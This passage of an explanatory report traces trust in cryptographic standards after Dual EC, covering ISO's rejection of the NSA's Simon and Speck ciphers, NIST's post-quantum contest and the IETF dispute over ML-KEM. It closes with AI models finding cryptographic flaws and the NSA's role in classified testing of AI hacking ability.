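The argument about rivals is stronger. A successor would need technical skill, money for years of public review, a reputation for fairness and a guaranteed group of users. NIST has guaranteed users because many US agencies must follow its standards. Europe has excellent cryptographers but no equivalent institution. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and several senior European cryptographers said that Germany, France and the United Kingdom had opposed a joint effort before the United Kingdom left the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent its early years in Crete, far from most of the people it needed to influence. A large technology company could pay for a competition, but others might doubt that it would judge the entries impartially.

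Japan's experience with its own ciphers supports Kostyuk and Landau's argument, since even a technically respectable alternative from a democracy did not displace NIST's choices. Japan set up a committee in 2000 to recommend ciphers for government use, including Japanese designs. One of these, Camellia, was added to several open-source libraries, but few people outside Japan adopted it.

Kostyuk and Landau discount China and Russia as international competitors to NIST because other countries fear that Beijing and Moscow would use their standards for surveillance. This fear may explain why few foreigners choose Chinese or Russian ciphers, but it does not show how far either country has turned away from NIST at home. China has its own family of ciphers and requires them in many domestic systems, and Russia maintains national standards known as GOST. Both efforts began before 2013, so Dual EC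 did not cause them, although it gave their supporters a good argument.

South Korea fits the thesis less well. Kostyuk and Landau listed it among the countries that had the skills to write cryptographic standards but had chosen not to, although it had begun its own competition for quantum-resistant algorithms in 2021. It announced four winners in January 2025. A country can do this to build up its industry or as insurance, without believing that NIST's standards contain back doors. The thesis therefore explains well why nobody has replaced NIST internationally, but it does not show that NIST regained all the trust it had lost, because governments can keep using its standards while they prepare alternatives.

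### The rules and the staff in 2026

NIST does not appear to have replaced the 2016 version of NISTIR 7977, so its promises on comments, attribution and competitions still apply. But these promises are agency policy, which NIST could change without asking Congress.

NIST may no longer have the staff to make the rules work. Kostyuk and Landau's latest figure for the number of its cryptographers is from 2019. In May 2025, the press reported that the head of the Computer Security Division, which includes the cryptographers, and about a dozen of its other staff were leaving under the Trump administration's early-retirement offers. It is unclear how many of them worked on cryptography or whether NIST has since replaced them. If NIST now has fewer cryptographers, it will depend more on outside researchers to check what the NSA tells it.

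## The rejection of NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers at ISO

After Dual EC, NIST wanted outside experts to vet the NSA's designs. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, by Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, quotes Kelsey as saying in 2015 that NIST would encourage the agency to bring its algorithms to "conferences and standards organizations", with two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as examples. The US delegation had already proposed both to ISO in October 2014. This time the NSA openly named itself as the designer, but it would not fully explain the design, and in April 2018 ISO's cryptography group cancelled the project. Ashur and Luykx, then at KU Leuven in Belgium, took part in the debate and opposed the ciphers.

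### Two ciphers for cheap devices

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, which encrypt a message in blocks of a fixed size. The NSA published them in June 2013 for devices such as door locks, light bulbs and radio tags, whose chips have little space or power for encryption. Simon suits purpose-built hardware and Speck suits software. Each comes in ten versions, with blocks of 32 to 128 bits and keys of 64 to 256 bits.

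Both are very simple. Speck splits a block into two halves, *x* and *y*, and repeats a short round 22 to 34 times, depending on the version. In most versions, a round with key bits *k* does this:

new *x* = ((*x* rotated right by 8 bits) + *y*) ⊕ *k*

new *y* = (*y* rotated left by 3 bits) ⊕ new *x*

Rotating a number shifts its bits along and moves those that fall off one end to the other. Simon uses the logical operation AND where Speck uses addition. Neither cipher has lookup tables like the S-boxes that made people suspicious of DES, but the NSA never explained some of the constants in Simon's *key schedule*, the procedure that derives the key bits for each round.

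The NSA told Reuters that it wanted companies that sell to the government to build the ciphers into their products, and that ISO approval would make this more likely. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) also quotes Curtis Dukes, a former head of the NSA's defensive arm, who said there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed the ciphers. Ashur and Luykx point out that ISO approval also weakens the legal position of a country that bans products containing the cipher, because World Trade Organization agreements presume that national rules based on international standards are lawful.

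### How ISO adopts a cipher

Ciphers go through a working group of ISO's security subcommittee, which meets twice a year. Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a report by a member of the British delegation, says a new technique typically takes at least three to four years to go from a study period through successive drafts to publication. The group generally expects a technique to have been public for at least four or five years, to have withstood analysis and to meet an industrial need. Simon and Speck were 16 months old when the United States proposed them.

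Individual experts discuss the early drafts. Once they consider a draft mature, the national standards bodies vote on it, with one vote per country, and any country that votes no must give its reasons. ISO's rules, which also bind its committee on AI, require consensus, meaning that no important party keeps opposing a draft over a substantial issue. If consensus is in doubt, the group may accept a two-thirds majority.

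These rules favour a persistent proposer. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. Ashur and Luykx write that opponents had to approach each country individually and that dissenters bore the burden of proof. The project's editors, who answer comments and revise the draft, also have considerable power. The editors for Simon and Speck were Doug Shors and Louis Wingers, two of the NSA employees who designed the ciphers.

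### The missing explanation

Designers of a new cipher normally publish a *design rationale*, which lists the attacks they tried and explains choices such as the number of rounds. It saves outsiders from repeating failed attacks and gives them a claim to test. The NSA published Simon and Speck without one. In the first round of comments, the United States and Russia supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected. The next call for comments left out the question of whether ISO should standardise the ciphers.

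By the October 2015 meeting in Jaipur, about half of the experts who had commented said that the ciphers' security was not yet well understood and asked for more information. Wingers replied that supplying a rationale was not the designers' job. NSA delegates also argued that public research on the ciphers had reached a plateau. Newcastle University's report shows that this was wrong. Within six months, new attacks had reduced the *security margin*, the share of a cipher's rounds that the best known attack does not reach. Margins for some versions of Speck had been as high as 46 per cent, but by April 2016 the margins were all around 30 per cent.

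That month in Tampa, some experts demanded proof that the ciphers contained no back door. The NSA's delegates correctly answered that nobody can prove this for a block cipher and that no cipher in ISO's standards came with such a proof, so the demand was unreasonable. The request for a design rationale was much more modest, but the editors replied in writing to the experts' security concerns that ISO had already decided to start the project.

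### The compromise on block size

The experts had more success with their objection to small blocks. If an encrypted block repeats under the same key, an eavesdropper can learn something about the messages. There are 2⁴⁸ possible 48-bit blocks, but a repeat becomes likely after about 2²⁴ of them, or about 100 megabytes of data, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. With 64-bit blocks, a repeat becomes likely after about 34 gigabytes, and with 128-bit blocks, after about 300 billion gigabytes.

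The NSA defended the smaller versions by arguing that very small devices encrypt very little data. It nevertheless withdrew the 48-bit versions in October 2016 and everything below 128 bits in April 2017. The withdrawals made the proposal safer but weakened the case for it, because the NSA had mostly promoted the efficiency of the smaller versions.

At the April 2017 meeting in Hamilton, New Zealand, the Americans also handed out a 22-page explanation of the design, nearly four years after publishing the ciphers. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a blog post from the Berlin business school ESMT, called the document basically a summary of other researchers' work. The NSA now said the ciphers had an average security margin of about 30 per cent but did not show how it had chosen the number of rounds.

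Opponents tried to reconstruct the margin from figures in the NSA's paper. For Simon with 128-bit blocks, the figures implied that the best single statistical pattern lasted about 37 rounds, and the designers estimated "very conservatively" that combining many patterns might add 50 per cent. With one more round at each end, an attack would reach 57 or 58 of the 68 rounds in the version with a 128-bit key, leaving a margin of about 15 per cent. When critics raised this, the designers lowered the 50 per cent to 25, which brings the margin back to about 29 per cent. They based the new figure on outside research and their own unpublished analysis, so outsiders could not fully check the NSA's claim about the margin.

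### The votes

| Date | Who voted | Question | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Countries at the meeting | Start a first draft | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| April 2016 | Experts at the meeting | Move to a national ballot | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| February 2017 | National bodies | Approve the draft | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | National bodies | Approve the 128-bit versions | 15 | 7 | 68% |
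| February 2018 | National bodies | Approve the 128-bit versions | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The shares leave out the many abstentions. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* says that "a solid majority" of participating countries supported the ciphers in all three national ballots. That is true of the votes cast, but in the first ballot 26 of the 49 countries abstained and only 15 voted yes.

The August 2017 ballot passed the two-thirds threshold by one vote, and the ESMT post predicted that the NSA would soon have its standard. The rule on consensus prevented this. At the next meeting, in Berlin, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. The group decided that serious opposition remained and held another ballot, in which support fell below two-thirds.

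At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, the editors asked for a fourth ballot. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The group explained that the ciphers were "not properly motivated" and that their security was "not sufficiently understood". It added that this was not a judgement on their quality.

### Caution or politics?

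Ashur defends the refusal on the grounds that the NSA failed to do what ISO expects of any proposer. In a statement reported by Tech Monitor, he said the agency would not justify its choice of constants and instead attacked critics as incompetent. He found the Russian and Chinese delegations, which had proposed their own ciphers, much more cooperative. On this view, the process worked because sceptical experts demanded evidence from a proposer with a record of suspected sabotage, and rejected its ciphers when it would not provide that evidence.

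The opposing view is that ISO refused two sound ciphers because of who had designed them. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them because nobody had broken them, although he told Menn that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent". The Israeli delegate Orr Dunkelman said, "I don't trust the designers". Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, denied that the refusal was political. But they also argued that doubts about the ciphers would damage ISO's reputation whether or not the ciphers were secure, and a proposer cannot answer that argument with technical evidence.

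There is little reason to suspect a back door like the one in Dual EC. Ashur and Luykx quote a question that shows how hard it would be to hide one: "Where are we going to install a backdoor, in the AND or the XOR?" They also note that a block cipher with a secret trapdoor would amount to public-key encryption, because anyone could use it to send messages that only the holder of the secret could read. Known public-key systems need much more complex mathematics than Simon or Speck. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, also doubted that the ciphers had back doors.

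A more realistic worry is that the NSA knows a method of attack that academics have not discovered, as it did with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. The agency says in its information paper that it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. This assurance is broader than the one it gave for DES, but outsiders still cannot verify it.

Public research has so far supported the NSA. As of July 2026, no practical attack on the full version of either cipher was known. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which Dunkelman co-wrote, lists attacks on 23 of the 32 rounds of the smallest Simon and 14 of the 22 rounds of the smallest Speck. These attacks would be only about four and eleven times faster, respectively, than trying every key. In the same study, five AI models tried to break a large collection of ciphers. None broke Simon or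 Speck at full strength, although Claude Mythos 5 broke even the hardest of three weakened versions of Speck.

Attacks that researchers can run in practice reach fewer rounds. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) reports recovering keys from the smallest version of Simon in all 100 trials when it was cut to 14 rounds, and in 75 per cent of trials when it was cut to 15. Public understanding of the larger versions is less complete. *Finding New Differential Characteristics on SPECK Family* (Kurahara, Sakamoto and Isobe, 2025) establishes the best differential patterns for up to 11 rounds of Speck with 128-bit blocks, and the full cipher has at least 32 rounds.

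The ciphers were therefore probably sound, and distrust of the NSA clearly made their critics more determined. The refusal was still reasonable, because ISO had to decide on the evidence available in 2018, and the main request, for a proper design rationale, was one that cryptographers make of any designer. Refusing also did little harm. ISO had already standardised two other lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA, and in 2023 NIST chose Ascon through an open competition. Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones, switched to another method after a backlash.

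The NSA does not seem to have changed its approach much. In August 2024, three of its researchers published another cipher, ARADI, with security analysis that Bellini, Formenti and colleagues (2024) described as minimal.

National voting only narrowly worked as a safeguard here. It depended on a few countries with capable cryptographers who kept attending meetings for years, and the second and third national ballots differed by a net change of one vote. The same voting rule would let a small group of governments block a good standard for their own reasons.

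### A second committee

Simon and Speck became part of ISO standards anyway, about six months after the refusal. A different subcommittee, which handles automatic identification, had prepared standards for protecting the link between a radio tag and its reader. ISO (2018) published the Simon standard in October, and the Speck standard followed in November. In its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, the NSA welcomed the standards and listed military uses for radio tags, such as tracking supplies and controlling entry to buildings.

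ISO issued second editions of the Simon standard (ISO, 2026) and the Speck standard (ISO, 2026) in March 2026. Both allow 64-bit and 96-bit blocks, which the NSA had dropped from its proposal to the cryptography experts. ISO cautions in the Simon text that some versions may not suit every application, but leaves guidance on choosing between them outside the standard's scope.

There is a technical case for using Simon and Speck in radio tags. Tags have very little circuitry and send little data, so small blocks are less dangerous there than in general use. ISO standards usually take years, so the work on radio tags had almost certainly begun before the vote in Wuhan. The timing therefore doesn't show that the NSA went looking for an easier committee after it lost.

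Even so, the cryptography group's refusal did not bind the radio-tag subcommittee. A proposer that can approach several committees needs only one to agree, and radio-tag specialists are less likely than cryptographers to ask how a cipher's designers chose the number of rounds. Manufacturers can now truthfully say that their tags use Simon or Speck in line with an ISO standard, and few buyers will know that ISO's cryptographers rejected them. ISO could prevent this by requiring its other committees to use only ciphers that the cryptography group has approved.

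## The competition for post-quantum standards

ISO's cryptographers turned down Simon and Speck largely because the NSA would not fully explain them. During the same years, NIST was choosing new public-key algorithms in a contest that anyone could enter. Outsiders could attack every design, and NIST published its reasons for each choice. The winning designs came from outside the intelligence agencies, but the contest did not end the arguments about the NSA's influence.

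### The threat from quantum computers

Public-key encryption lets two computers that share no secret agree on one over an open line. RSA, the oldest method in wide use, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve methods rely on the difficulty of finding *s* from the points Q and *s*Q, the same problem behind Dual EC. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could solve both problems. His method turns each into a search for a repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can find far faster than an ordinary computer can.

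No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography yet. But an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists, so secrets that must be kept for decades are already at risk. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Ciphers such as AES are much less exposed, because the best known quantum attack only speeds up the search for the key, which a longer key offsets.

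### Eight years of public attack

NIST called for entries in December 2016. Each team had to supply a full specification, working code, a design rationale and an analysis of known attacks. ISO's experts spent years trying to get roughly the same material from the NSA.

| Date | Stage | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Entries close | 82 received, 69 accepted as complete |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
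| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First winners | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| August 2024 | First standards | 3 |

Each time NIST narrowed the field, it published a report comparing the designs and explaining its decisions. Cryptographers debated both on an open mailing list, and NIST took formal comments on the draft standards for about three months in 2023. The competition was the largest test so far of the process rules NIST had rewritten after Dual EC.

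Outsiders broke some entries within days, but two of the most striking attacks came late in the competition. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM Research broke it in February 2022. He could recover the secret key of its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for further study. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

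Both attacks are good evidence for open contests, because they came before NIST had standardised either design and anyone could check them. They are also a warning, because Rainbow and SIKE had each survived more than four years of the contest, and the theorem used to break SIKE was older than SIKE. An agency whose mathematicians had noticed earlier that the theorem applied to SIKE could have kept quiet and hoped that NIST would standardise it.

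A second method based on different mathematics can protect against an undiscovered flaw in the first. In 2014 Rivest urged NIST to approve such a second method for every purpose. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup to its main method of agreeing on keys.

### The dispute over Kyber

That main method is Kyber, which NIST renamed ML-KEM in the final standard. It hides a user's secret in linear equations that contain small random errors. Without errors, such equations are easy to solve. For example, 2*x* + *y* = 11 and *x* + 3*y* = 18 give *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. If each total may be off by one or two, several answers fit. ML-KEM uses hundreds of unknowns and keeps only remainders after division by 3,329. No publicly known attack can recover the secret in a feasible time.

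A back door like the one in Dual EC would be hard to hide in ML-KEM. Each user's equations come from a fresh random seed, so a designer has no fixed points like P and Q to choose. A cryptographer posting as FiloSottile argued in Hacker News' *NSA and IETF, Part 2* (2025) that ML-KEM has "mathematically no place" for a "nobody but us" back door. As with Simon and Speck, the remaining worry is that an agency knows of an attack that nobody else does.

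Daniel Bernstein, who had entered rival designs in the contest, challenged NIST's estimate of the security of Kyber-512, the smallest version. NIST wanted Kyber-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which it estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. In 2022 an Israeli military research group published an improved attack that, in theory, could break Kyber-512 with slightly fewer operations than that. NIST replied that the attack needed an enormous amount of memory, and that moving the data would make it much harder to carry out.

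In October 2023 Bernstein wrote that NIST had calculated this extra cost wrongly, by multiplying two quantities it should have added. Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps, and each step takes 10 units of work for calculation and 50 for fetching data. The total is 1,000 × (10 + 50), or 60,000 units. Multiplying the two costs instead gives 1,000 × 10 × 50, or 500,000 units, which makes the target look much safer than it is.

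Dustin Moody, who led the contest at NIST, said the agency disagreed with Bernstein's analysis. He added that the question had no scientifically certain answer and that intelligent people could hold different views. Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles, two researchers based in the Netherlands, had questioned the improved attack because its assumptions contradicted known results. If they are right, Kyber-512 may never have fallen below the required security level.

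The dispute matters less in practice than it appears to. An attack that took a few bits less work than breaking AES would still be far out of reach, and NIST recommends the larger ML-KEM-768 as the default. Even so, Bernstein's objection to the arithmetic deserved a more detailed public answer than an appeal to differing views. He could raise it because NIST had put its reasoning in writing, whereas Lexar had no such explanation to examine when it studied the DES S-boxes.

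### The records lawsuit

Bernstein also wanted to know what the NSA had told NIST during the contest. He requested the records in March 2022 and sued that August. NIST had shared its files before. Its *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016) lists the emails, presentations and meeting notes on Dual EC that NIST gave its outside reviewers in 2014.

The records NIST released after the lawsuit include a list of its "post-quantum cryptography team" with many NSA members, and a reference to a meeting with someone from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Bernstein said NIST had not been open about this involvement.

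The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, so contact between them is unsurprising. The published records do not appear to show that the NSA changed a selection. But NIST had promised to acknowledge every significant contribution, and it should have disclosed how many NSA employees worked with its team without a cryptographer having to sue.

### Two locks or one

*Hybrid encryption* guards against a failure of the new mathematics by combining it with the old. Two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, then derive one key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The elliptic curve still protects the traffic against ordinary computers if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, and ML-KEM still protects it if someone builds a large quantum computer.

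The extra protection adds little overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, puts the overhead at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. An ML-KEM-768 public key is already 1,184 bytes long, so the additional key increases the size by less than 3 per cent.

The NSA nevertheless prefers ML-KEM alone. Its rules for national-security systems, CNSA 2.0, specify the largest version. The agency has said that it trusts the algorithm and does not require a hybrid for security. One algorithm is simpler to build and test than two, and users who adopt a hybrid will probably have to remove the elliptic-curve part later. The French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend hybrids.

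On the IETF TLS mailing list, participants argued over whether the NSA follows its own advice. The NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products requires two independent layers of encryption. A supporter of standalone ML-KEM replied that the rule requires different vendors, not different algorithms. That is a fair reading, but the NSA still does not rely on a single layer for this data.

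### The argument at the IETF

The NSA's place in internet standards had been in dispute since the Snowden disclosures. In December 2013 the cryptographer Trevor Perrin asked for Kevin Igoe, an NSA employee, to be removed as co-chair of the Crypto Forum Research Group, which advises the IETF on cryptography. Perrin objected to how Igoe had handled a password protocol called Dragonfly, and argued that Igoe's employer made him unsuitable for the post. Lars Eggert, who chaired the IETF's sister research organisation, refused in January 2014. He said that a co-chair had little power over a group's conclusions, and that an NSA affiliation was not a sufficient reason to remove one.

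The hybrid dispute shows how much a chair can matter in the IETF's standards work. The IETF has no membership and does not count votes. A working group's chairs decide whether it has reached "rough consensus", which allows some people to remain opposed.

In April 2025 the chairs of the group responsible for the web protocol TLS asked whether the group should adopt a draft on using ML-KEM alone. Two weeks later they announced that the group had adopted it, and Bernstein appealed. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, had the decision re-examined, and the reviewer agreed with the chairs in a message to the IETF TLS mailing list.

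The draft needed a further call for objections before it could be published. After the first such call ended in November 2025, co-chair Joseph Salowey (2025) found no consensus to publish the text as it stood. A second call in February 2026 did not settle the matter either. Bernstein (2026) accused the chairs on his blog, cr.yp.to, of hiding a result that had gone against the draft.

The chairs held a third call from 24 June to 8 July. On his campaign page, Bernstein accused the NSA of "packing the room" (cr.yp.to, 2026) and pointed to a supporting message from an NSA employee, Mike Jenkins, who had never written to the group's list before. Another participant replied on the Cryptography mailing list that Jenkins had attended IETF meetings for years. Bernstein also urged readers to join the group's list and send objections, so both sides could bring in people who had not done the group's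 work.

*NSA and IETF, part 9* (Bernstein, cr.yp.to, 2026) counts 82 objectors and names six NSA employees who supported publication. Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that supporters outnumbered opponents overall. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official, asked for the numbers and the method of weighing them. Salowey answered that the messages were public and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

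Weighing expertise is sensible when anyone can join a mailing list for a day. But the chairs published a fraction without saying whom they counted, so nobody could reproduce it. ISO's ballots on Simon and Speck were clumsier but produced exact counts.

According to *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), opponents of the draft said it created security risks, exceeded the working group's charter and broke the IETF's policy of designing protocols to resist mass surveillance. Supporters answered that software already included standalone ML-KEM, and that other standards bodies, including the one for Wi-Fi, wanted a stable document to refer to. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, stressed that the draft only explains how to use standalone ML-KEM for those who choose it.

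The authorities rejected Bernstein's appeals. The most recent denial came on 30 June from the Internet Architecture Board, the last technical body to hear them. Bernstein also objects that appeals against the chairs go first to the responsible area director, Deb Cooley, whom he links to the NSA. His complaint has some force whatever her conduct, because an appeal should go to someone with no apparent stake in the outcome.

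The IESG opened the final round of comments on 30 July. Eleven days later the IETF published the hybrid version, *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026), as a proposed standard. The standalone version, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was still a draft in September, and there appears to be no public record of a final decision since. The draft is informational, and its entries in the official register are marked "N", meaning the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable.

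The objectors did improve the draft. During an ML-KEM exchange, one side recovers the exact random number that the other side drew from its generator. If that generator had a back door like Dual EC's, the number could reveal the generator's state. The draft now warns about this and cites the experiments by Checkoway and colleagues.

The evidence for sabotage is weak. NSA employees supported the draft under their own names, the agency had published its preference, and it requires ML-KEM for its own secrets. That requirement is not conclusive, because the NSA also said it wanted Dual EC for its own use. A reader's comment on LWN (2025) pointed out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's codebreakers or its defenders are behind the request. From what is publicly known, the NSA is openly lobbying for a weaker safety margin. Users can protect themselves by choosing the hybrid, and NIST's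 2026 plan confirms that hybrids can qualify for federal certification. Companies that wanted to replace the constants in Dual EC could not do so and still qualify.

### Weaknesses found by AI

AI models now contribute to the kind of public attacks that NIST's contest depended on. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two results its researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST contest, and the model took about 60 hours to find the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other result improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the usual ten. Neither result affected systems in use.

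Matthew Green, who had worked on the Juniper analysis, wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can run the HAWK code against a weakened version and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that AI codebreaking has arrived at the best possible time, while the world is still moving to new algorithms.

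On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, this time affecting some cryptography already in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports.

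Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, but they moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption up to the first half of 2027.

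No public evidence shows that anyone planted these flaws or that the NSA already knew of them. But they survived years of open review, so a long record without a published break is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The same tools could also expose deliberate weaknesses sooner. The flaw in GEA-1 went unpublished for 23 years, mainly because ETSI had kept the cipher secret. If a design is published, a state would now have to hide its weakness from automated attacks as well as from academics.

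The findings weaken the "nobody but us" assumption. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. In their statement, they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". An agency that keeps a mathematical flaw secret can no longer safely assume that rivals will need decades to find it.

For now, only two companies and the government they told have the details. Withholding them gives users time to change their systems, and publishing a working attack at once would be reckless. But the government includes the NSA, which could use the same weeks or months to read foreign traffic. The companies have not given a publication date, and outsiders cannot yet check the assurance about NIST's new standards.

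The discovery also affects the choice between hybrid and standalone encryption. The companies have not said whether elliptic curves are among the weakened methods. If they are, the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid offers less protection than expected, but the hybrid is still at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone. If a flaw could stay hidden in mathematics that cryptographers had trusted for decades, the newer mathematics of ML-KEM could also contain one, and saving 32 bytes does not justify the risk of relying on it alone.

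## The US AI testing centre and NSA's classified benchmark

The NSA has formal power in American AI testing, whereas in the dispute over post-quantum encryption its employees had to argue for the agency's preference on a public mailing list. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA helps build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and its director makes the final decision on which models count as dangerous. A week later, the press reported that administration officials had told the civilian US AI testing centre to stop publishing its own assessments.

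### From safety institute to standards centre

The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute still published some results, including those from a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it ran jointly with its British counterpart.

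That October, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the government's AI testing. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models, and the NSA would develop classified tests of how much a model could help an attacker. The split made sense because the NSA, unlike most civilian scientists, knows what a capable hacking team can already do, while a body inside NIST could publish its methods and deal openly with companies.

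The June 2025 renaming removed "safety" from the institute's title. The centre remains within NIST and is industry's main point of contact in government (NIST, 2025). According to NIST, it still leads only "unclassified evaluations", but it also works to prevent burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to ensure US "dominance" of international standards. Foreign readers can therefore expect its results to reflect a national point of view, which the centre does not hide.

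On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could also measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, which blurred the 2024 division. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms.

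The announcement was gone within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions, and no public explanation appears to have followed. The deletion removed the official account of what the government had agreed with the companies, and the agreements themselves do not appear to be public. It did not conceal much, however, because the press had already covered the announcement.

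### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

The page disappeared during a dispute over who should test AI models. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from full public release because it was so good at finding software flaws, and the White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported one early plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government.

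Another proposal would have put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, but Commerce officials resisted it. A person familiar with the dispute called it a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

The intelligence agencies had support in both parties. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He also wanted Commerce to have a role. The NSA was already testing Mythos by then.

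A draft order in May would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it hours before the planned signing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. The final order gave the NSA the most important decision and Commerce only the right to be consulted, though it did not create a new centre inside the intelligence community.

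### The text of section 3

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The three are the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the NSA's director; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Letters and articles about the order paraphrase these testing rules in different ways, so its exact wording is important.

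| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and determine the threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, Commerce (through NIST) |
| Make "such a determination" | NSA director | National cyber director, the science and technology assistant, CISA, others in the Department of War as appropriate |
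| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with AI developers | The same offices as for the benchmark |
| Select trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Nobody named |

The second row is ambiguous. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows the passage on the benchmark and the threshold, where the only determination mentioned is setting the threshold. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold and does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, and most other commentators take the sentence to mean that the director decides whether a given model crosses the threshold. On either reading, the director has to consult several offices, which do not include NIST, but does not need their agreement.

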